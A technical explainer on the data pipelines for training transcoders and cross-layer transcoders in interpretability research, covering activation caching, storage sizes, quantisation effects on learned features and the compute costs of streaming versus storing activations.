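# Activation pipelines and training data for transcoders

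## What a transcoder is trained on

A transcoder is a neural network that stands in for an MLP layer in a language model and does that layer's job in a form people can interpret. Transcoders come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how language models compute their outputs. MLP layers have long been hard to interpret because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder replaces the neurons with a much larger set of units, called features, and keeps only a few of them active at any moment. Many features have a recognisable meaning. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) found one that responds to Polish surnames and another that responds to the semicolons between academic citations.

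Training a transcoder takes no labelled examples. Researchers run ordinary text through the language model and record an MLP layer's inputs and outputs for tens of millions to billions of tokens. Recording this data and feeding it to the trainer takes substantial engineering work. The choice of text affects which features the transcoder learns.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokeniser turns text into a list of integers, each an index into a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has a vocabulary of just over 50,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each integer and from then on keeps one vector per token. In GPT-2 small, each vector is 768 numbers long.

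These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they started from, so the vector is a running sum of everything computed so far. Researchers call it the residual stream. Writing $h$ for the residual stream at one token, a layer does this:

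$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attention}(h,\ \text{earlier tokens})$$

$$h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x), \qquad x = \text{Norm}(h_{\text{mid}})$$

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one place in the network for one token. A norm rescales activations to keep their values in a steady range. A transcoder is trained on two activations, the MLP input $x$ and the MLP output $y = \text{MLP}(x)$.

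The recording point depends on the model. In the Pythia family of research models, attention and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP input comes from $h$ rather than $h_{\text{mid}}$. Dunefsky and colleagues recorded the input just after the normalisation step, as did Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) in *Gemma Scope*, a large Google DeepMind release of interpretability tools for the Gemma 2 models.

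Since $y$ depends only on $x$, a recorded pair $(x, y)$ is a complete training example without the surrounding text. Computing $x$ requires that text, because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into $x$.

### The transcoder and the sparse autoencoder

Li and colleagues sketched the idea in 2023, and Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did so in January 2024. Later that year, Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to train transcoders on language models and test them in detail. Their transcoder has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

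$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly the feature responds to an input, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that the feature contributes to the output. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

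$$\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises a wrong prediction of the MLP output, the second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second term is what pushes most features to zero on any given token.

Later work mostly changes how the network reaches sparsity. A TopK activation function keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the rest, which removes the need for a sparsity penalty. JumpReLU zeroes each feature's value if it is below a threshold learned for that feature, and researchers usually pair it with a penalty on the number of active features.

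A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same encoder and decoder as a transcoder, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input. Its loss is $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ plus the sparsity penalty, where $x$ can be an activation from anywhere in the model. So an SAE needs one vector per token, while a transcoder needs an input and an output from the same token. If a bug in the pipeline shuffled inputs and outputs separately, the input would carry no information about the target, and the transcoder could do no better than predict the average output every time.

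Much of the published evidence on activation pipelines comes from SAEs, but the findings about storage, reading speed and shuffling should also apply to transcoders, with about twice the data per token. Lieberum and colleagues trained one suite of transcoders alongside their SAEs and made only two changes to the training procedure. They stopped initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they stopped subtracting the decoder's bias from the input. They made both changes because a transcoder's inputs and outputs are in different spaces, and neither change affects how the data is handled.

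### Measuring sparsity and error

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the mean MLP output over the dataset. A perfect transcoder has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the mean has an FVU of 1. For an SAE, $y$ is the SAE's own input. One of Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders, for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, had 32,768 features and an L0 of 44, so about one feature in 750 was active on a typical token.

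Neither number measures how much the errors affect the language model's predictions. To test this, researchers replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.

### Skip transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Plain transcoders have a mixed record on that last test. Dunefsky and colleagues found them equal to or better than SAEs trained on MLP outputs for GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. But on Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs did at the same L0. They could not say why, but the possible causes they listed included Gemma's different MLP design and implementation errors on either side.

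Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed a fix, the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Part of an MLP layer's computation is close to linear, and the extra matrix can handle that part so the features don't have to. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, putting an SAE into the model raised its loss by 1.10%, a plain transcoder by 1.23% and a skip transcoder by 0.73%. The skip transcoder's interpretability scores were no worse. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) draws the same conclusion from this work. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor release for the Gemma 3 models, also reports better reconstruction at a given L0 with the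 skip path than without it.

A skip transcoder trains on the same $(x, y)$ pairs as a plain one. The only extra requirement is a sample of activations before training begins, which Paulo and colleagues use to set $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the mean MLP output. They start the decoder and skip matrices at zero, so the network initially predicts the mean for every token and its FVU is 1.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) changes the data requirement much more. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used CLTs to trace computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features at layer $\ell$ read from that layer only, but each has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one:

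$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

The loss is the sum of $\|y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\|_2^2$ over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. A layer-1 feature in a 12-layer model helps predict all 12 MLP outputs, so its training signal depends on the errors in all of them. Each batch must therefore contain the pairs from every layer for each of its tokens. Training a per-layer transcoder (one that reads and writes at a single layer) for each of the 12 layers also requires all 12 sets of pairs, but the trainer can collect and use them one layer at a time.

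For GPT-2 small, the four designs compare as follows.

| Network | Input | Target | Numbers per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on MLP outputs | MLP output, one layer | the same vector | 768 |
| Transcoder | MLP input, one layer | MLP output, same layer | 1,536 |
| Skip transcoder | MLP input, one layer | MLP output, same layer | 1,536 |
| CLT | MLP inputs, all 12 layers | MLP outputs, all 12 layers | 18,432 |

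### One sentence through the pipeline

Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon." and a per-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small.

1. The tokeniser turns the sentence into integers, say six of them, counting the full stop. It joins them with neighbouring text to fill a sequence of fixed context length, pads the sequence if the text runs out, and in many setups puts a special marker at the start.
2. The language model processes the whole sequence in one forward pass. Its weights are frozen: nothing in this procedure changes the language model. By the time the vector for "noon" reaches a middle layer, attention may have added information about the ferry.
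3. At the chosen layer, the collection code copies the MLP input and the MLP output for each token. The six tokens yield six pairs, or 9,216 numbers.
4. The code drops unwanted positions. Lieberum and colleagues discarded the markers for the start and end of a sequence and all padding.
5. The pairs either go to disk as an activation cache, which later training runs can read again, or go straight to the trainer and vanish after use, which is called streaming. Ameisen and colleagues wrote theirs to a distributed file system.
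6. A shuffling step mixes the pairs with pairs from other texts, so that a batch doesn't consist of near neighbours. The six ferry pairs end up far apart. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within buckets of about a million activations.
7. The trainer draws a batch, 4,096 activations in the *Gemma Scope* recipe, and rescales it, because raw activations can differ in size by orders of magnitude from layer to layer. For their transcoders, Lieberum and colleagues divided inputs and targets by the same constant.
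8. The transcoder predicts the MLP outputs from the MLP inputs, the trainer computes the loss, and an optimiser adjusts the encoder and decoder. Then the next batch arrives.

In an early, small version of this pipeline, Dunefsky and colleagues trained each transcoder on 60 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in contexts of 128 tokens. Each transcoder had 32 features per dimension of the model's vectors, or 24,576 features for GPT-2 small. They streamed the data and used almost no storage. On a single A100 GPU, a run took about 30 minutes for GPT-2 small and about three and a half hours for Pythia-1.4B. Because the GPT-2 small runs were so short, they could do roughly 200 of them to find good settings for those transcoders.

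The batch size that Dunefsky and colleagues report is ambiguous. They give it as 4,096 "examples" and describe an example as a context of 128 tokens. If both statements are literally true, a batch would hold about 524,000 tokens and the whole run would last about 114 updates. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per update, so at their learning rate of 0.00002 the weights would barely have changed from their starting values. The batch size was more plausibly 4,096 tokens, which gives about 14,600 updates.

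Paulo and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens in sequences of 2,049, over 130 times the 60 million tokens used half a year earlier. Ameisen and colleagues used about 16 billion for their largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A researcher training on 60 million tokens can mostly ignore how the activations get to the trainer, but not at these later scales.

### Why the data problem is unusual

During training, a language model receives each token as a single integer and does a lot of arithmetic on it across many layers, so supplying data to the processors is comparatively easy. Supplying data to a transcoder is harder. A transcoder has only one hidden layer, so each update is quick, and each token arrives as 1,536 numbers for GPT-2 small or 4,096 for Pythia-1.4B. These figures are for one layer of a small model.

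Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch for an SAE with 131,000 features in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. If that batch had their standard size of 4,096, the SAE processed about 91,000 activations per second. For their smaller SAEs, moving the data onto the chips took longer than the update itself. A transcoder of the same width does about the same arithmetic per token but uses two vectors where the SAE uses one, so it should run short of data sooner.

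## How much disk an activation cache needs

The size of an activation cache is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{bytes} = N_{\text{tokens}} \times N_{\text{layers}} \times (d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}) \times b$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the widths of the MLP's input and output, and $b$ is the number of bytes per stored value (4 for 32-bit floating point, 2 for the 16-bit formats). Both widths normally equal the width of the residual stream. An SAE's cache needs only one of them. The formula doesn't include the number of features, and one cache can serve both narrow and wide transcoders, although researchers usually train the wide ones on more tokens.

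A GPT-2 small token takes 2 bytes as an integer, while its MLP input and output at one layer take 6,144 bytes in 32-bit precision, about 3,000 times as much. Dunefsky and colleagues streamed the activations for their 60 million tokens, but caching them would have taken only 369 GB for one layer, or 4.4 TB for all 12. Disk space becomes a problem with billions of tokens and wider models.

### The Gemma Scope caches

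Lieberum and colleagues stored all their activations in 32-bit precision. They report that 8 billion tokens took about 100 TiB for a single site, meaning one recording point in one layer, of Gemma 2 9B. That model's vectors are 3,584 numbers long, so the formula for an SAE gives

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes} \approx 104\ \text{TiB}.$$

(A tebibyte, TiB, is about 10% larger than a terabyte, and a pebibyte, PiB, about 13% larger than a petabyte.)

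Gemma Scope recorded activations at three sites per layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP layer. For the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and the 26 of Gemma 2 2B combined, the formula gives about 18 PiB at 8 billion tokens. The paper reports about 17 PiB, and rounding probably explains the difference.

The total on disk was higher, about 20 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues attribute the excess to some SAEs that needed 16 billion tokens, some that were trained on activations from the larger Gemma 2 27B, and a "generous buffer" of spare tokens. The 16-billion-token runs and the 27B model account for less than 1 PiB by the formula. Most of the rest must be the buffer and data they don't itemise, such as the inputs for their transcoders.

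Those inputs take up most of the extra disk space needed to train transcoders alongside SAEs. If a cache already holds MLP outputs for an SAE, a transcoder can use them as its targets, so only the MLP inputs need to be added. For Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors are 2,304 numbers long, 4 billion tokens of MLP inputs take about 34 TiB per layer, or 0.85 PiB for all 26 layers. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, and the SAEs used the normalised version, so a transcoder that predicts the output before normalisation can't reuse the cached outputs and would need a second new vector.

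With all three SAE sites on disk, it should be possible to compute the MLP inputs instead of storing them. Subtracting the MLP output from the residual stream after the layer gives the residual stream before the MLP, and normalising that gives the MLP input. The cache would have to keep the sites in the same token order. In a low-precision cache, rounding error in the residual stream would also carry over into the MLP input.

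McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes for the successor release, *Gemma Scope 2*, roughly five times as much as for the original. It covers five Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They kept the three SAE sites and added skip transcoders at every layer, with CLTs for the two smallest models. They don't break down the total, but by the formula, four vectors at every layer of all five models take about 10 MB per token in 32-bit precision, so 110 petabytes would hold around 11 billion tokens per model. The 27B model would take half of that space. The actual number of tokens was probably lower, since the release also covers the chat-tuned version of each model.

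### A cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B

An academic group is unlikely to have petabytes, and a CLT needs every layer at once. Draye, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, describe an open-source library for training CLTs and use Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, as a main example. It has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. For 300 million tokens in a 16-bit format, the formula gives

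$$3 \times 10^8 \times 16 \times (2{,}048 + 2{,}048) \times 2 \approx 39\ \text{TB}.$$

Draye and colleagues say that the uncompressed cache takes approximately 20 TB, but they don't show how they got the figure. Storing both inputs and outputs in 16 bits would take about twice as much, 39 TB, for the 307 million tokens they list for this run. The 20 TB might cover only inputs or only outputs at 16 bits per number, or both after rounding to 8 bits, since either would take 19.7 TB. The paper's stated baseline is a 16-bit format, which suggests that the figure covers only one side, but this remains a guess.

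Storing only the MLP inputs would halve the cache and is a reasonable design, though Draye and colleagues don't describe doing it. The MLP output depends only on the MLP input, so the trainer could keep the frozen MLP weights in memory and compute the targets as it goes. The 16 MLP layers of Llama-3.2-1B have about 0.8 billion weights in total, while the largest CLT in the paper has roughly 27.4 billion parameters. A training update takes about three times as much arithmetic per parameter as a forward pass, so computing the targets would add around 1% to the arithmetic of training.

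A run of 300 million tokens is also small. Paulo and colleagues used 8 billion tokens for their skip transcoders, and a two-sided 16-bit cache of Llama-3.2-1B for that many tokens would take about 1 petabyte.

### Fewer bits per number

The easiest way to save disk space is to store activations in a 16-bit format. *Cross-Layer Coding* (Tigges, 2025), another open CLT library, writes 32-bit activations by default and offers two 16-bit formats that roughly halve the disk space. Float16 is the more precise of the two, but it can't represent values above 65,504. Bfloat16 covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. Many language models already run in bfloat16, and storing their activations in that format loses no precision.

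Going below 16 bits requires quantisation, which replaces each number with a small integer. CLT-Forge uses symmetric quantisation with one scale per layer and has an 8-bit mode (int8).

1. Find the largest absolute value $m$ among the layer's activations and set the step size to $s = m/127$.
2. Divide every activation by $s$ and round to the nearest integer. The results lie between −127 and 127 and fit in one byte each.
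3. Group the integers and scale factors into fixed-size chunks and compress each chunk separately with zstd, a lossless compressor. The trainer can then load one chunk without unpacking the others.
4. When training needs the chunk, unpack it and multiply the integers by $s$.

Suppose the largest value in a layer is 12.7. The step is then 0.1, and an activation of 0.62 rounds to 0.6. A single activation of 127 would increase the step to 1, so 0.62 would round to 1 and 0.4 would round to 0. Language models do produce such outliers, often in the same few channels (positions in the vector).

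Zstd gives short codes to byte values that occur often, and it saves the most space when the integers cluster around zero. LZ4 is faster but only replaces repeated byte sequences, which are rare in activations, so it should save less.

Draye and colleagues report that their 8-bit mode reduces storage by a factor of 4 to 7 relative to float16, and that it shrinks the Llama cache from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. Their 4-bit and 2-bit modes reduce storage by a factor of 7 to 12, with larger errors. If the two-sided cache starts at 39 TB, the 8-bit mode would reduce it to between 6 and 10 TB.

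Going from 16 bits to 8 saves only a factor of 2, so zstd must provide a further factor of 2 to 3.5. That is a lot for lossless compression of this kind of data, and it suggests that outliers are making the quantization step large. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a layer's activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, apart from rare outliers as large as $70\sigma$. The step is then $s = 70\sigma/127 \approx 0.55\sigma$. Rounding adds an error with variance $s^2/12$, about 2.5% of the variance of the activations, and an ideal compressor could store the integers in about 2.9 bits each, 5.5 times smaller than float16.

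Draye and colleagues report that the cache reproduces the activations with a 2–3% loss of accuracy, which is consistent with this reading, although they don't define the measure. If it is correct, the 8-bit cache holds only about 3 bits of information per number. Most activations fall on a handful of the 255 available levels, which causes both the high compression ratio and the error.

### What compression does to the learned features

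Draye and colleagues say that the effect on the CLT's reconstruction is similar, another 2–3%. This does not show whether the CLT learns the same features. Yeung (2026) tested that directly in *How Small Can We Go?*, but only on SAEs at residual-stream sites.

Yeung ran GPT-2 small once over 20 million tokens, kept the layer-6 activations in 32 bits as a master copy, and converted that copy into 13 compressed formats. He then trained a TopK SAE on each, with the same random seed and the same tokens in the same order, so that only the stored bytes differed. He counted a feature as kept if its activations on held-out text correlated above 0.9 with those of a feature in the new SAE. He included only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which made up about 40% of each SAE's features.

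Some formats store a single scale for each token's vector. Others first standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which stops a few large channels from setting the scale for the rest. The table gives results from one seed, along with a control in which only the seed changed.

| Cache format | Bytes per token | After zstd | Features kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
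| Float16 | 1,536 | 1,419 | 60.6% |
| 8-bit, standardised and rotated | 772 | 709 | 53.8% |
| 8-bit, one scale per token | 772 | 511 | 46.6% |
| 4-bit, standardised | 388 | 304 | 38.0% |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 388 | 146 | 15.6% |
| 32-bit, different seed | 3,072 | not reported | 23.0% |

Storing the cache in float16 lost almost 40% of features, but most of that loss has little to do with precision. When Yeung changed one value in a million in the 32-bit cache by the smallest possible amount, the retrained SAE kept only 70.5% of the features, while retraining on identical bytes kept all of them. Training amplifies almost any difference, however small, into a somewhat different set of features. Many of the missing features shifted rather than vanished, as 89.8% survived the same tiny change when the correlation threshold was 0.7 instead of 0.9.

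The different-seed control is therefore the fairer comparison, since researchers already accept that much variation whenever they pick a seed. Standardised 4-bit storage changes the learned features less than a new seed does, but 4-bit storage with one scale per token changes them more. The difference is larger in Pythia-1.4B, where the unstandardised 4-bit cache kept 2.8% of features at layer 8 and 0.8% at layer 16, compared with 15.7% and 18.4% for a new seed.

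Yeung also looked at the 774 features that reappeared under both of the other seeds, which are arguably the ones most worth keeping. Float16 kept 95.7% of them, and 8-bit storage with one scale per token kept 91.5%. A 4-bit format with standardisation and a fixed random rotation kept 88.8%, while 4-bit storage without standardisation kept 58.9%. The rotation made no detectable difference at 4 bits, so standardising alone should be enough. Standardising takes almost no extra disk space, because the whole cache needs only one mean and one standard deviation per channel.

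Zstd shrank unstandardised 4-bit data by a further factor of 2.65 and standardised data by only 1.28. As suspected, the unstandardised format compresses so well because it uses few of its levels, which also makes it lose more of the signal. Cutting dimensions was worse than cutting bits. Keeping 256 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, took 512 bytes per token and kept 7.8% of features.

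These failures did show up in reconstruction error. The SAE's FVU was 0.1355 with float16, but 0.1968 with unstandardised 4-bit storage and 0.3640 with the 256 principal components. With standardised and rotated 4-bit storage, however, the FVU was 0.1359, almost the same as with float16, even though the share of features kept fell from 60.6% to 37.7%. Draye and colleagues offer a small change in reconstruction as evidence for their compressed cache, but we can infer little from it about which features the CLT learned.

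Yeung's main runs used only 33 million training tokens, counting repeats, while *Gemma Scope* used billions. With ten times the training, SAEs from different seeds agreed on 42.3% of features instead of 23.0%, and standardised and rotated 4-bit storage still did slightly better than a new seed. Unstandardised 4-bit storage fell further behind. Longer training seems to make well-chosen compression safer but not to fix poor compression, though nobody has checked this at billions of tokens.

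He also tried using the saved space to cache more text. A standardised 4-bit cache of 79 million tokens takes the same disk as a float16 cache of 20 million. SAEs trained on either cache matched 32-bit SAEs from other seeds on the same share of features, 32.6%. But even in 32 bits, fresh text had no advantage at that scale over rereading the same 20 million tokens, so the extra text had little chance to help. A transcoder that trains on billions of tokens might benefit more.

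### Do these results carry over to transcoders?

The outlier problem should carry over to CLT-Forge, which sets one scale for a whole layer. This is coarser than one scale per token, because the largest activation in the layer fixes the step for every token. The 4-bit and 2-bit modes therefore look risky unless the user standardises the channels first. The 8-bit mode is harder to judge. Yeung's 8-bit formats all did much better than a new seed, but none compressed nearly as far as CLT-Forge reports.

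The percentages probably won't carry over to transcoders, because an SAE's input and target are the same rounded vector, while a transcoder's input and target have separate rounding errors with different effects. Error in the target is mostly noise that the transcoder can't predict, so much of it averages out over many tokens. But it does limit how low the FVU measured on the compressed cache can go. If rounding adds 2.5% to the variance of the targets, the measured FVU can't fall much below 0.025. That hardly matters for the Llama CLT in the CLT-Forge paper, whose FVU was about 0.25, but it would matter for a much more accurate transcoder.

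Rounding error in the input can turn a feature on or off when the feature's value is close to the threshold, and averaging doesn't undo that. Computing the targets from the stored inputs, as suggested above to save disk space, would at least make each target exactly what the MLP layer outputs for the rounded input.

The activation function may matter too. With JumpReLU, which CLT-Forge uses, Yeung's float16 SAE kept 26.4% of features and his standardised and rotated 4-bit SAE kept 26.1%, compared with about 24% for a new seed. These figures are too close to rank the formats.

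Nobody appears to have run this comparison on any transcoder. It would take little compute on a small model. Yeung estimates that the controls need four training runs and two evaluation passes per site, plus one run for each format under test.

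## Streaming from the live model or storing activations

A trainer can stream activations straight from the language model instead of storing a petabyte cache. Streaming takes almost no disk space but repeats the language model's computation for every run. Caching does that computation once, but the stored activations take up disk space until the experiments end.

Some setups combine the two with a rolling cache. The live model fills a buffer, the trainer draws batches from it, and the model refills it as it empties. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint report by researchers from five organisations, calls this the practical approach for most researchers and suggests a buffer of at least a million tokens. The model does as much computation as in plain streaming if the trainer uses each activation once, and less if the trainer reuses activations.

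Another hybrid sends the activations from one forward pass to several trainers. Five transcoders with different sparsity settings can train on the same batch, or transcoders for different layers can each train on their own layer's activations from the same pass. The researcher has to choose all the settings before the pass starts, and the GPUs have to hold all the transcoders at once.

### A cost model

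Suppose that running one token through the language model costs $F$ and training on it costs $T$. Writing its activations to disk costs $W$, reading them back costs $R$, and storing them costs $s$ per day. For $N$ tokens, a reuse count of $r$ and a cache kept for $D$ days, the totals are:

$$C_{\text{stream}} = rN(F + T)$$

$$C_{\text{cache}} = N(F + W + sD) + rN(R + T)$$

The reuse count is the number of times training reads each activation, over all runs and passes. Ten runs that each make one pass over the data give a reuse count of 10, and so does one run that makes ten passes.

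Both totals include the training cost $rNT$, so it cancels out of the comparison. Caching is cheaper when

$$r > \frac{F + W + sD}{F - R},$$

provided that reading an activation costs less than recomputing it. Otherwise caching never pays off. The number of tokens cancels out too, because a larger corpus increases the cost of both modes in proportion.

A single run can reuse each activation many times. The tutorial for *Cross-Layer Coding* stores activations for 2 million tokens and then trains for 50,000 updates of 4,096 tokens, so it reads each activation about 100 times. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov report that this kind of repetition does little harm to SAEs. Quality depended mainly on the number of unique activations, and after a short initial phase, replaying a stored set worked about as well as adding fresh activations. Yeung's small experiment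 with repeated tokens also suggested that repetition does little harm. The result probably holds for transcoders too, since it doesn't seem to depend on the target being the same vector as the input, but Koriagin and colleagues tested only SAEs. If it holds, even a researcher who plans a single long run could benefit from a modest cache.

### Running the model compared with training the transcoder

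The compute used to train the transcoder doesn't affect which mode takes less compute overall, but it does affect how much the choice matters. Researchers usually estimate the compute for both the language model's forward pass and the transcoder's training in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per token for each parameter of the language model, one to multiply and one to add. Training takes about 6 per token for each parameter of the transcoder, because working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many FLOPs as the transcoder's own forward pass.

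Training a transcoder halfway up Gemma 2 9B only requires running the model as far as that layer, which uses about 4.5 billion parameters and takes 9 billion FLOPs per token. A transcoder with 16,384 features has two matrices of 16,384 by 3,584, or 117 million weights, and training it takes about 0.7 billion FLOPs per token. Gemma's forward pass therefore takes about 13 times as much compute as the training step. If all the GPUs were equally efficient, streaming would need about 13 GPUs running Gemma for every one training the transcoder.

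Training a CLT takes far more compute than running the underlying model to produce activations. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, or roughly 210 hours on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU) at half its peak speed. Sending the same tokens through Gemma's 2.6 billion parameters takes about $5.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, 1.4% as many. Training takes so much compute because the CLT has many decoder vectors. The estimate implies about 63 billion parameters, 24 times as many as in Gemma.

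The table compares the two compute requirements for several designs. The training compute for the CLTs follows from Ameisen and colleagues' estimates, and the other figures come from the 2-and-6 rule.

| Design | Forward pass (billion FLOPs per token) | Training (billion FLOPs per token) | Forward pass ÷ training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One transcoder, 16,384 features, middle of Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 0.7 | 13 |
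| One transcoder, 131,072 features, same layer | 9 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| One transcoder, 1,048,576 features, same layer | 9 | 45 | 0.2 |
| 42 transcoders, 16,384 features each, one per layer of Gemma 2 9B | 18 | 30 | 0.6 |
| CLT, 2 million features, Gemma 2 2B | 5.2 | 380 | 0.014 |
| CLT, 5 million features, Gemma 2 9B | 18 | 2,300 | 0.008 |

When streaming for a narrow per-layer transcoder, the forward pass takes most of the compute, so a researcher who plans many runs should avoid repeating it. They can cache the activations or share one pass among all 42 layers, and sharing reduces the ratio from 13 to 0.6. Streaming adds about a fifth to the compute of each run for a very wide transcoder and around 1% for a CLT. Avoiding that 1% requires a cache that holds every layer.

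The factor of 6 assumes that the trainer does the arithmetic for every feature, including the inactive ones. Sparse kernels, GPU routines that skip inactive features, greatly reduce training compute, so the forward pass becomes a larger share of the total. Ameisen and colleagues didn't use them but say that, in principle, they could reduce a CLT's FLOPs by a factor of up to half the number of layers. With the maximum reduction, a factor of 13 for Gemma 2 2B, the forward pass would take about 18% as much compute as training. McDougall and colleagues did use sparse kernels for their multi-layer networks, and the effective FLOPs grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

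### Gemma Scope's argument for storing

Lieberum and colleagues say they stored 20 PiB of activations because the disk space, though considerable, was cheaper than regenerating the data for every SAE. This depends on several conditions, most of which they state.

The release contains more than 2,000 SAEs, many of them trained on the same activations. It covers about 200 sites in the 2B and 9B models, with two widths at each site and several sparsity levels for each width, or roughly ten SAEs per site. The narrower SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens and the wider ones mostly on 8 billion, so the released SAEs alone imply a reuse count of about 7 or 8. Runs for tuning the settings would raise that count.

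They also didn't know in advance which settings they would want. They say generating activations on the fly would have been better if they had known, presumably because one pass could have supplied all the trainers. But they wanted to vary the sparsity separately from other settings and retrain SAEs whenever they liked.

Lieberum and colleagues had disks fast enough to keep up with their trainers. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data requires reading more than 1 GiB per second, and training several at once requires more unless the trainers share reads. They accept that slow disks, or a hard limit on disk space, would favour streaming.

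They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They say the exact numbers depend on the model and infrastructure, but they expect the relationship to hold in general.

Gemma Scope used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. By a rough estimate, one pass of 8 billion tokens through both Gemma models takes about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, only 0.3% of that total. If each of the 2,000 SAEs had needed its own forward pass up to its layer, the passes would have taken around $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs and more than doubled the total.

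They could also have avoided that extra computation by streaming, with one pass feeding an SAE at every site. Doing this ten times with different settings would have taken about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs in forward passes, or 3% of the total. But around 200 SAEs would have had to train at once and at the same speed, and one crash could have held up all the rest. With a cache, each SAE can start, stop and restart on its own, which may have mattered more to the project than the saving in computation.

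### Checking the price of storage

We can test the price premise with public prices. Sending 8 billion tokens through a model with 9 billion parameters takes

$$2 \times (9 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOPs},$$

or about 80 hours on an H100 at half its peak speed. If an H100 costs 3 dollars an hour, which is an assumed price, regenerating the activations once costs about 240 dollars.

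The cache takes about 115 TB, either for one SAE site in 32-bit precision or for a transcoder's inputs and outputs in 16-bit precision. At 0.79 dollars per terabyte per day, a typical price for Amazon's standard cloud storage, it costs about 91 dollars a day. Ten days cost 910 dollars, almost four times as much as regenerating the data, and 100 days cost 9,100 dollars, or 38 times as much. At these prices, the opposite of the claim is true. The comparison also understates the advantage of regenerating, because a site in the middle of the model needs only half a forward pass, and a full pass would regenerate every other site as well.

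Lieberum and colleagues may still have been right about their own costs, because a company with its own data centres doesn't pay cloud prices for disks. A hard drive that costs 20 dollars per terabyte and lasts five years works out at about one cent per terabyte per day, before electricity, servers and spare copies. At that price, storage would cost about 13 dollars for ten days and about 130 dollars for 100 days, compared with 240 dollars for regeneration.

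Their forward passes may also have taken longer than the estimate assumes. They used 32-bit precision in all their experiments, and if that includes running Gemma, each pass could have taken several times as long as in 16-bit. They trained most of the SAEs on TPUv3 chips, which have about an eighth of the peak speed of an H100, and may have used similar chips to collect activations. These explanations are guesses, but together they could account for the claim.

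The table shows the smallest whole number of reuses at which caching is cheaper, using the same prices and ignoring the cost of reading and writing.

| Time in storage | Cloud storage, full forward pass | Cloud storage, half a forward pass | Own disks, half a forward pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 days | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 100 days | 39 | 77 | 3 |

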